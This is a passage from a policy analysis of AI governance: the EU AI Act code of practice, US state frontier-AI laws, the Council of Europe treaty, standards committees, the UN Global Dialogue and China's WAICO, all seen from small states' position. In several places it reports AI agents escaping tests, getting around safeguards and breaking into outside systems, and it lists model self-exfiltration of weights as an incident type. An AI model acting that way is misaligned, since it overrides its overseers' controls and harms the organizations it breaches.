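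The code's safety chapter applies only to models with what the Act calls "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 basic arithmetic operations. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters wrote that they had expected only 5 to 15 companies to be covered. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

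Nine independent experts, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the chapter. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, chose them from applicants. They did not represent governments, so a Canadian could help lead the work even though Canada had no vote.

Other people's access depended on who they were. European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the arrangements:

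- Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups, could comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks.
- AI developers could do the same, and also had separate workshops with the chairs in each drafting round.
- EU governments followed the work through the AI Board, a committee of their representatives.
- The AI Office invited foreign public bodies as observers if they already worked on the risks of general-purpose AI.

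The last rule favoured governments with a testing institute or similar body, which most small states lacked. The timetable was also tight, especially for a ministry with only two digital officials to watch for the call. The AI Office opened registration in midsummer, on 30 July 2024, and the European Commission limited the opening meeting to eligible participants who had signed up by 25 August, 26 days later.

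The first draft drew 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission. The process was much more open than the drafting of TRIPS, for which a dozen companies and their allies supplied a proposal. But the developers had more time with the drafters than anyone else outside the EU institutions. There is a practical case for this, since developers know which tests are feasible, but they also have an interest in tests that are cheap to pass.

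### What a developer has to do

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is built around a document much like the frameworks that companies promised at Seoul. A company that signs the code must describe how it will assess risks, define risk levels, and say what protections each level requires. It must finalize this framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five working days of finalizing it.

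Before release, the company must do a full assessment, in which it identifies what could go wrong, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether that risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds protections and assesses the model again. It then sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day of release. For its most capable models, it must usually update the report at least every six months.

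AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* emphasizes that qualified outsiders must also evaluate the model. The code allows some exceptions, which the company must justify in its report.

The deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out
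- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules on fundamental rights

The deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days after it ends.

The code leaves the hardest decision to the companies, which set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge a weak justification, but the code does not list capabilities at which every developer must stop. Compared with Seoul, the code mainly adds a regulator with the right to see the companies' reasoning.

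Even that right has an exception, because a company may redact its model report if another country's national security laws require it. Most of the leading developers are American, so the United States could in principle limit what European officials learn about a dangerous capability, even though the EU controls access to its own market.

People outside the EU see even less, because companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove sensitive material.

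### Who signed, and who is under investigation

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list, and neither is Meta, which declined to sign in 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that companies that signed expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the Commission of forcing companies to sign.

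Signing also gave companies a continuing role. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*, reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others held the first meeting of a task force on applying the code in January 2026. The AI Office chairs the group, which discusses guidance and technical developments. Accepting the results did not give foreign governments a similar role.

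The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Office can demand documents, get access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Office's evaluators can also get source code. Several of the smaller countries in the American trade deals have partly promised not to demand source code.

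According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the first formal requests went out on 24 August. In October the Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests that summer and broken into other organizations' systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January. As of early December, the Commission officially said it had only asked for information and was assessing the replies. It had not fined anyone under these rules.

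The case will be a difficult first test because the Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed whether the Act applies. The Commission can point out that the code covers a model's whole life, including development before release. The companies can answer that a voluntary code cannot extend the Act. If they win, the EU will have little control over what developers do with a model inside their own offices, where some of the worst incidents of 2026 began.

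The Commission's questions also show how far other countries can rely on it. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, what the companies had changed, and where the EU was affected. A hospital in Ghana would benefit if the answers led a developer to secure its tests. But if the hospital were the victim of an incident, nobody in Brussels would have a duty to investigate on its behalf.

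Even the EU is short of staff for this. When the drafters finished the code in 2025, they wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the strictest duties still depend on what developers report about themselves.

### California, New York and Illinois

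Three American states have also passed laws on frontier models. California's has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. Foreign governments had no vote on any of these laws, but California's matters abroad because so many of the leading developers have their headquarters there.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares California's law with an early version of New York's. New York then changed its law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the final thresholds, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the new penalties.

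| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Annual revenue at which the fullest duties begin | No minimum | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

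A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined 3% of it, or €600 million. California's fine is far smaller, so a large company could treat it as a minor expense, although it might still worry about lawsuits and its reputation.

When several laws cover the same incident, the shortest deadline can determine how fast a developer investigates. Suppose a developer confirms on 1 March 2027 that its model helped attackers break into a bank, and that the incident counts under all three sets of rules. It has to tell New York by 4 March, the EU by 6 March and California by 16 March. It will probably investigate fast enough to meet New York's deadline and send much the same facts to all three. If the attackers also robbed a bank in Ghana, the Ghanaian regulator might not be told, even though the developer has already written a report.

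The Illinois legislature borrowed many of the core duties in its frontier AI law from California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. None of the best-known developers is based in Illinois, yet it added the most demanding rule in the three states' laws. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

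The auditors must have experience with frontier models and no financial conflict of interest. Companies will have to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted version of the report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Regulators everywhere will be able to read these, so the Illinois rule may give a small foreign ministry more information than the EU's confidential reports do.

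*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits check whether companies follow their own standards. The audits make commitments harder to ignore but do not strengthen them. A developer that has removed a promise to pause from its framework could easily pass.

Copying also weakened New York's law. The state originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but cut both by 90% when it moved closer to California's law. It kept its shorter reporting deadline. A foreign government that relies on these state laws also depends on American politics. The Trump administration wants federal rules to replace the patchwork of state laws, and Congress could override all three without consulting anyone abroad.

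### A treaty that leaves companies to each government

The Council of Europe's 46 member states and the EU negotiated its convention on AI with eleven other states: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. This gave Costa Rica and Uruguay a role they did not have in drafting the EU's or California's rules, but no African state took part.

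The most important dispute was over private companies. The United States wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies unless a government chose to extend it to companies, while the European Commission wanted companies covered. The final text applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government must address the risks but can choose between applying the treaty's rules and taking "other appropriate measures".

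This fits one of the strategies that Benvenisti and Downs describe. A human-rights treaty on AI would have meant much less without the United States, which has most of the leading developers, so the other governments had a strong reason to keep it in. The United States did not need a European market to win this concession. It also did not need a second forum, because staying out would have left its companies as free as before.

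Ten parties signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. They included the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, but also Andorra, Iceland, Moldova and San Marino. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, must ratify the convention before it can take effect. States that had no part in the talks can join only after it takes effect, and only if the existing parties agree unanimously to invite them.

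A small state that joins the convention gets a binding text with little about frontier safety. The convention requires governments to assess risks to human rights and democracy, and to consider whether some uses of AI call for a ban. It has no test for dangerous capabilities and no reporting deadline. It excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security.

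### The standards committees

Engineers write much of the detail that treaties and laws leave out. The main international committee on AI, SC 42, belongs jointly to ISO and the IEC, two organizations that publish technical standards. Its best-known standard covers how an organization manages AI, and companies can get certified as meeting it.

A national standards body that joins as a participating member can vote and propose experts for the working groups, while an observer can comment but not vote. Participating members' votes formally count equally, so Rwanda's would count as much as China's. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

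Experts write the standards earlier, in the working groups, and their employers usually pay for their time and travel. A company that sells AI can treat this as a business expense, but a small state has to pay for it from its budget and often has no local firm to share the cost. In the earlier calculation for a ministry with two officials, standards work took 64 of the 147 days available for all AI forums. Helping to write a standard would take much longer than attending the meetings.

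The American national body runs SC 42's secretariat, which organizes the work and circulates the drafts. The role is administrative and brings no extra votes, but it means an experienced organization handles every draft.

Europe's own committee, JTC 21, has a Danish secretariat and writes standards to support the AI Act, mainly for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and medical devices. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding part of the law. National bodies from outside Europe have no vote on these standards, but American companies can send experts through their European subsidiaries, so a foreign company may have more access than a foreign government.

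These committees have so far mattered less for frontier models than the EU code has. That could change, because companies may rely on international standards to meet parts of the code's safety chapter. If SC 42 publishes a standard for testing dangerous capabilities, that standard would become a convenient way to comply with European law, even though most small states cannot afford to follow the committee's work.

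### What small states can gain from ready-made rules

Data protection offers the best precedent for countries copying rules made elsewhere. Uruguay modelled its 2008 law on European rules, and in 2012 the European Commission recognized its protection as adequate. European companies can therefore send personal data to Uruguay without extra safeguards, which helps its technology firms compete for business. Andorra, the Faroe Islands and New Zealand have the same status. None of the four had a vote on the European law, but all gained easier data transfers by matching it.

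The AI Act has no comparable reward for a country that copies its rules on frontier models. Such a country mostly saves drafting time. Illinois had far more lawyers than most small states and still started from other legislatures' work, which suggests copying is often just sensible. But copying everything would be a mistake, as OAPI's members found with patents.

A small state might do better with a very short law, which could require developers to send it a copy of any report about an incident that harmed local people, by the same deadline that applies in the EU. Suppose a developer earns €300,000 a year in the country. If the government demands a special test that costs €2 million, the developer will leave. But if the developer has already written an incident report for Brussels, sending a copy to a second regulator might cost a few thousand euros, so staying would still be worthwhile.

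This would let the small state use a rule made elsewhere to get information it now lacks. It would not give the state any influence over what counts as an incident, and the state would need at least one official who could understand the report. A country with a trade deal like Cambodia's might also have to argue about whether the report contains "proprietary knowledge". No government is known to have tried this for frontier models.

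### Market size or the number of forums?

The EU code and the state laws have influence abroad because of market size or where developers are located, so merging the international forums would not remove that influence. In the earlier example about reporting deadlines, a state got better terms if it could do well without an agreement. The EU would enter a universal negotiation with a law already in force, so it could accept failed talks more easily than a country with no law and a market too small to make one effective. Market size would give some states an advantage in that negotiation too, as it did in the trade talks that produced TRIPS.

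A central body could still help modestly by giving outsiders a right to comment. WTO members already have to notify one another of many draft technical rules for goods and consider the comments they receive. This requirement probably doesn't cover most frontier models, because people use them over the internet. If a similar duty applied to AI laws, Ghana would still have no vote on EU rules, but its officials would no longer have to find out about comment deadlines on their own.

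The number of forums matters more where one text refers to another. The EU code draws on the testing network and on international standards. Kenya and Singapore have small markets, but both belong to the network, which gives them some chance to influence what European regulators later endorse. Tanzania has no such chance, and would need people in several bodies to follow all the texts that feed into the code. Fragmentation and a shortage of staff cause this disadvantage, although the texts get their force from the European market.

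The EU seems to think it needs international agreement as well as the influence its market gives it. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that Brussels renewed its push for a global AI agreement after the American elections of November 2026, and is working through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, warned that incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face often cross borders and will probably happen again. The EU can fine a developer that sells in Europe, but it has much less control over one that does not.

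## The United Nations dialogue and China's new AI organization

The EU can press for a global agreement at the UN and rely on its own market for leverage if the talks fail. Most governments have no market that a frontier developer would mind losing, so they depend more on forums that every state can join. Two of these took shape in July 2026: the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

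### Forty scientists and a yearly meeting

The August 2025 resolution that created the Dialogue also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel assesses the evidence on AI's capabilities, risks and effects. At the Dialogue, governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups hear the panel's findings and discuss how to govern AI.

The panel's 40 members serve as individual experts and do not represent their governments. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that they come from all five UN regions and that the selection covered 140 countries. The General Assembly adopted the original resolution by consensus, but the United States strongly objected when the members came up for approval on 12 February 2026. The Assembly approved them by an overwhelming vote, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves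 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). No state has a veto in the Assembly, so American opposition could not stop the panel from starting work.

In a preliminary report published on 1 July, the panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend any policies because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence. In September the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. A ministry with no AI engineers can use this work for free to check what developers tell it, but it still has to decide for itself which rules to support.

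The Dialogue has a limited mandate. The United Nations describes it as a place for discussion that ends with a summary by the two co-chairs, and says that this lets every country take part on an equal footing. That is probably true, but partly because countries don't negotiate a text that a large delegation could dominate. The mandate also excludes military uses of AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

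### What governments agreed on in Geneva

The UN counted delegations from 163 countries at the first Dialogue, so 30 member states did not attend. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at nearly 170 states. Either figure is far higher than the hundred or so governments at the Paris and New Delhi summits. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains that the Trump administration regards governance by an international body as an obstacle to innovation.

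Financial help for attendees depended on donations. The UN lists four contributors: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry. CADE's *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI governance* says that one of the German foundations paid for travel and up to three nights in Geneva. Its fellowship was for civil society experts, so a small foreign ministry could not have used it to send a second diplomat. The programme had 12 official sessions and 59 side events, with up to two thematic discussions at the same time, so a one-person delegation had to miss part of it.

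The consultations before the meeting drew 1,532 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing power and institutions. Most other groups ranked safety first.

The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary on 8 September. They saw views converging in four areas, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

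- AI could do a great deal for development if governments weigh the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop and govern AI, and closing them will take sustained investment.
- Governments must protect human rights throughout an AI system's life, and children in particular.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring everyone together.

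None of the four items on the co-chairs' list mentions testing before release, capability thresholds or incident reports. Frontier safety had been on the agenda, since one of the four thematic discussions was about safe and secure AI. UN Secretary-General Guterres had also asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them, according to the UN's automatic transcript. The co-chairs evidently did not hear enough agreement on frontier safety to include it.

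Even the item on human rights may overstate the agreement. Scholars writing for EJIL: Talk! compared governments' statements and found no reference to human rights in those from Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, a bloc that speaks for most developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked human rights law. The scholars thought access to the technology was the theme most likely to produce commitments.

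The people who led the safety discussion wanted more. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, call for independent tests against agreed thresholds before any new system is released. They also want developers to publish their safety protocols, and they propose a trust fund for participation like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel.

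Their most practical proposal is for the UN to build a common safety baseline from existing texts. They name the OECD principles, the G7 code, the companies' commitments at Seoul, the UNESCO recommendation, and standards from ISO and the American agency NIST. UNESCO and ISO are open to nearly every country, but the other four come from selective groups of countries, a set of companies and a single government. A UN baseline would give states that had no part in drafting these texts a chance to comment and perhaps make amendments, but they would start from other people's wording. Costa Rica's minister seems comfortable with that, since her country based its national strategy on international frameworks and starting again would take years.

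A universal organization can also be fragmented internally. At the Dialogue, UN officials reported 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies, only 87 of which involved more than one body, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. A minister seeking help with testing models could easily spend weeks finding the right office. The UN has built an online directory of the initiatives, which should shorten the search.

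### What is left for New York

The second Dialogue, in May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs must also hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The results will feed into a September 2027 review of the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on technology.

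In Geneva, the two ambassadors who co-chaired the dialogue could summarize what they had heard without getting governments to agree on a text. When a text must be agreed, any government can hold out for changes. An American delegation could resist anything resembling a global rule on frontier models, and a developing country could resist anything resembling a limit on access. The co-chairs had already acknowledged in their summary that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. Keohane and Victor's argument about climate suggests that the agreed text would be vague or that the leading AI powers would ignore it.

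The new co-chairs are the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people, and South Korea, which has a testing institute and hosted the Seoul summit. Staff from the ITU, UNESCO and two UN offices support them. Few other arrangements in AI governance give a very small state drafting help it could not otherwise afford. This support resembles the kind of secretariat that, according to Benvenisti and Downs, powerful states usually try to limit.

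The Dialogue's future is uncertain, however. The UN calls it a recurring annual event, but participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize noted that the General Assembly has so far mandated only one more session. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* adds that the Dialogue has no explicit legal authority to turn discussion into action. An incident definition that many governments used domestically would be a good result for the New York session, because it would not require that authority.

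### What governments asked for in September

World leaders gathered at the General Assembly two weeks after the summary came out. AI came up in 128 of their 194 statements, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Jahangir and Hendrix collected what governments outside the main AI powers said that week:

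| Government | What it asked for | Attitude to safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI | Wants a common legal framework quickly |
| Barbados | Rules that every state has had a chance to shape | Wants rules, and a say in them |
| South Africa | An African stake in the rules, and more processing of minerals in Africa | Wants a say in rules on development and use |
| Pakistan | A slower pace that does not restrict access | Takes the case for slowing down seriously |
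| DR Congo | A fund for building capacity | Puts the gap between countries first |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, training and affordable access | Puts the gap between countries first |
| India | Each nation's right to develop its own models | Puts national priorities first |
| Nigeria | AI for health, farming, schools and public services | Wary of rules based on fear |
| Argentina | Limited liability and tax incentives for AI companies | Against regulating in advance |

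A few sentences from a speech are weak evidence of a government's policy, as Nigeria's record at the summits suggests. Even so, the positions vary widely. Türkiye wants a treaty, while Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objects to giving governments this power at all. A chair could easily write a paragraph on access that nearly all nine would accept, but one on capability limits would probably lose the support of Argentina and Nigeria at once, and India would want to know who sets the limit.

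Cai and Guan explain such differences mainly by what each country is able to do. They sort developing countries into four types:

- Most African Union members put development first.
- Southeast Asian states try to balance outside rules with their own needs.
- India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have enough technology or money to seek their own path.
- Small island states in the Pacific and the Caribbean rely on international and regional institutions, partly because they depend on others for regulatory templates.

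India and Nigeria fit well. Barbados does work through institutions, but it was demanding a share in writing the rules and had agreed to host the panel's second meeting in person, in the same month as the Bridgetown summit. Argentina fits less well, because Milei's beliefs explain its position better than its computing power does. Cai and Guan expect developing countries to cooperate loosely on particular subjects, such as the price of computing power or data in local languages, rather than form a single bloc. Their examples do not include frontier safety.

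South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo both linked AI to their mineral resources, and the Congolese prime minister mentioned cobalt. These resources could give them leverage. If one negotiation covered both AI and minerals, an African coalition might offer reliable mineral supplies in return for computing power and prompt reports of incidents. But the UN Dialogue is not a negotiation, and minerals are on the agenda of the American-led Pax Silica partnership. Whether or not anyone planned it, this separates the subjects in the way that Benvenisti and Downs think prevents weak states from trading votes.

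France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened the Council's own meeting on 23 September, its first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Only 15 of the UN's 193 members sit on the Council, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the meeting. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed ways for states to verify what models can do, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Bengio wanted a common definition of an incident and a shared reporting system.

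These proposals were more specific about frontier safety than most of the speeches in the table. Developers' public support for rules is useful, but it also means governments with no technical staff may again start from a company's draft.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, disagreed about whether the UN should be involved at all. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China has consistently favoured international bodies. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the two countries on AI incidents, which left out the other 191 UN members even though they have an interest in it too. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

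### Pacing and gatekeeping

At the Security Council, Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, stated most carefully what many developing countries fear. Several heads of leading AI companies had just called for slower development. Dar took the calls seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", in which a few countries or companies control who gets the technology.

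Whether pacing does this depends on how the rule works. Suppose we could measure a model's ability in points. The leading country's best model has 100 points and a follower's has 60, and both gain 20 points a year. After three years:

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 160 | 120 | 40 |
| Nobody may go above 110 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Approved developers slow down to 10 points a year; nobody else may go above 70 | 130 | 70 | 60 |

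The numbers are invented, but the last two rules both slow the leader down. A common ceiling gives the follower time to catch up. The licensing rule in the last row widens the gap, although it may sound responsible, because only the leading developers qualify. It resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes only the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and which Pakistan has never joined.

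There is still a safety argument for the third rule. If a 110-point model can help someone make a virus, letting ten more countries build one increases the danger, and licensing keeps the number of developers small enough to inspect. A government could accept that argument and still ask for something in return, such as guaranteed use of the approved models at a fair price and a say in who gets a licence.

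The fear is plausible. In the summer of 2026, the American government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica then wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models. Pakistan has more reason to worry about losing access than these close partners of the United States do.

The warning can also be misused, because a developer or government that dislikes limits can call any safety rule gatekeeping. Ministers who cannot test models themselves will find it hard to judge whether that is true. Pakistan's position is more useful for setting conditions like those above than as a reason to refuse every rule.

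### What China's organization has agreed so far

On 16 July, a week after the Geneva Dialogue, Pakistan's foreign minister was in Shanghai to sign the agreement founding WAICO. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Guterres attended the ceremony, so China could present WAICO as adding to the UN's work rather than competing with it.

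China's foreign ministry and Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) both report that 29 countries signed that day. The ministry names the representatives of Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the founders. There is some evidence from outside China that Brazil took part, since Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) identifies a Brazilian minister among the founders' representatives at the ceremony. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations attended the AI conference that opened in Shanghai the next day, which means that many of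 China's guests had not joined the new organization.

Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). These eight bring the total from 29 to 37, one fewer than the 38 founding members reported in EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Either another country signed later, or the figure of 29 left out China. Either way, WAICO has about a fifth as many members as the UN.

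Some of the criticism of this membership is a little unfair. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize said that WAICO had no Western and few African members, and called it more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. No large Western economy has joined, but about a third of the founders are African, including Togo, Sudan and Tanzania, a much larger share than in the testing network.

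The complaint about commitments is stronger. In its announcements, China has not explained how members will vote, who will pay or what members have to do. A coalition of small members could outvote China if each state has one vote, but if votes depend on contributions, China could control the organization by paying most of its costs, which it may well do at first as host. China holds about 26% of the votes at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it also started. That is enough to block the most important decisions, because they need three-quarters of the votes.

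Small states that signed before these rules were public took a risk, but it is not yet a large one. Only China is known to have ratified the agreement, so the others could still ask for one vote per member or a limit on any single donor's share.

The announcements contain almost nothing on frontier safety. "Safe" is one of the three adjectives in the stated aim, but there is no plan for testing, thresholds or incident reports. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presents the organization as a response to developing countries' calls to close the digital divide. Founding agreements often leave the detail for later, so the lack of a plan does not prove that WAICO will ignore safety. Chinese law already deals with misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, and China may prefer to handle these risks at home.

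### More offers or less time for safety?

Two new forums with different sponsors could help small states by giving them more than one offer. They could also take up the time of their few officials with subjects the sponsors have chosen, while safety gets less attention. The other commitments of WAICO's founders provide some evidence on both possibilities:

| WAICO founder | Some of its other commitments |
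|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Pax Silica; a new ITU commission that brings together national leaders and heads of companies |
| Indonesia | The Seoul ministers' statement on dangerous capabilities; a US trade deal that limits access to source code |
| Brazil | The Bletchley declaration; a guest at the G7 summit in June 2026 |
| Georgia | The Council of Europe convention on AI, which it signed in 2024 |
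| Togo | The ITU commission |
| Brunei and Vietnam | The Pacific trade agreement, with its own clause on source code |

Kazakhstan is the best example in support of the optimistic view. It joined Pax Silica in late June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, so neither Washington nor Beijing had made it choose. The two offers differ enough that both are worth having. Pax Silica has announced grants of $1 million to $50 million and might help a member keep its access to American models. China promises help with building AI at home, and its companies publish models that anyone can download. A government that can use both is in a better position than one with only one supplier, although Chatham House describes choosing between proprietary American systems and open Chinese ones as difficult for countries that depend on foreign technology.

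There is no good evidence yet that either sponsor improved its offer because of the other. Kazakhstan also has more to bargain with than most countries, because it has minerals that both sides want and a deputy prime minister responsible for AI. Six of the eight countries that signed in late July, including Dominica, which has about 70,000 people, did so through their embassies in Beijing. Joining this way takes little effort, but an ambassador who handles every subject is unlikely to have negotiated much of the text.

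Latin America and the Caribbean look more divided. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica in June, while Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela and Dominica are founders of WAICO. No country in the region is known to belong to both. Some of this division follows older alliances. El Salvador, Guatemala and Argentina also have trade deals with the United States that they would not want to endanger, so joining WAICO may not be a realistic option for them.

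The earlier calculation for a ministry with two digital officials supports the worry about staff time. The UN Dialogue and WAICO, neither of which has yet produced a rule about frontier models, together took about a third of the days available for AI and left too few for the technical committees. Cai and Guan, whose own centre is in Shanghai, argue that seats in such forums matter less than the ability to evaluate models and regulate what a government buys. If they are right, the ministry would benefit more from one trained evaluator than from a third membership.

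The claim that rivalry has diluted safety is weaker, because the summits had dropped their language on catastrophic risk by February 2025, five months before China proposed WAICO. Governments also ranked capacity-building above safety in the UN's own consultation, where they were not choosing between sponsors. Brazil and Indonesia had signed strong warnings about frontier AI, and they did not have to withdraw them to join WAICO, which is mostly about development. Neither country is known to have made a safety proposal inside WAICO. Such a proposal would be good evidence that countries with overlapping memberships can carry norms from one forum to another.

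Rivalry already extends to model testing, where it could affect safety more directly. At the ITU's summit in July, a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative for organizations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. The initiative could appeal to countries outside the network of testing institutes, such as Tanzania. If the initiative and the network competed to help, Tanzania might get better tests in Kiswahili and could compare the results. But, as with Kelley's election monitors, a government that had already decided to buy a model could ask whichever group was more likely to approve it.

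## Small and middle states take the initiative in autumn 2026

The small states that joined the UN Dialogue or WAICO in July were mostly joining something others had designed. In September, Finland and Norway wrote a text on frontier safety themselves and invited other leaders to sign it. France followed in November with a longer text that AI companies could also sign. Two weeks later, Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. These efforts produced no binding rules, but they are the best evidence so far against the view that having many forums simply lets well-resourced states set the agenda.

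### Three demands in 240 words

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published their appeal on 21 September 2026, in the week when world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is only about 240 words long. It mentions recent cases in which AI systems got around test safeguards and broke into real systems, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face in July. The leaders then make three demands:

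- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These must include mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and evaluations they trust.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

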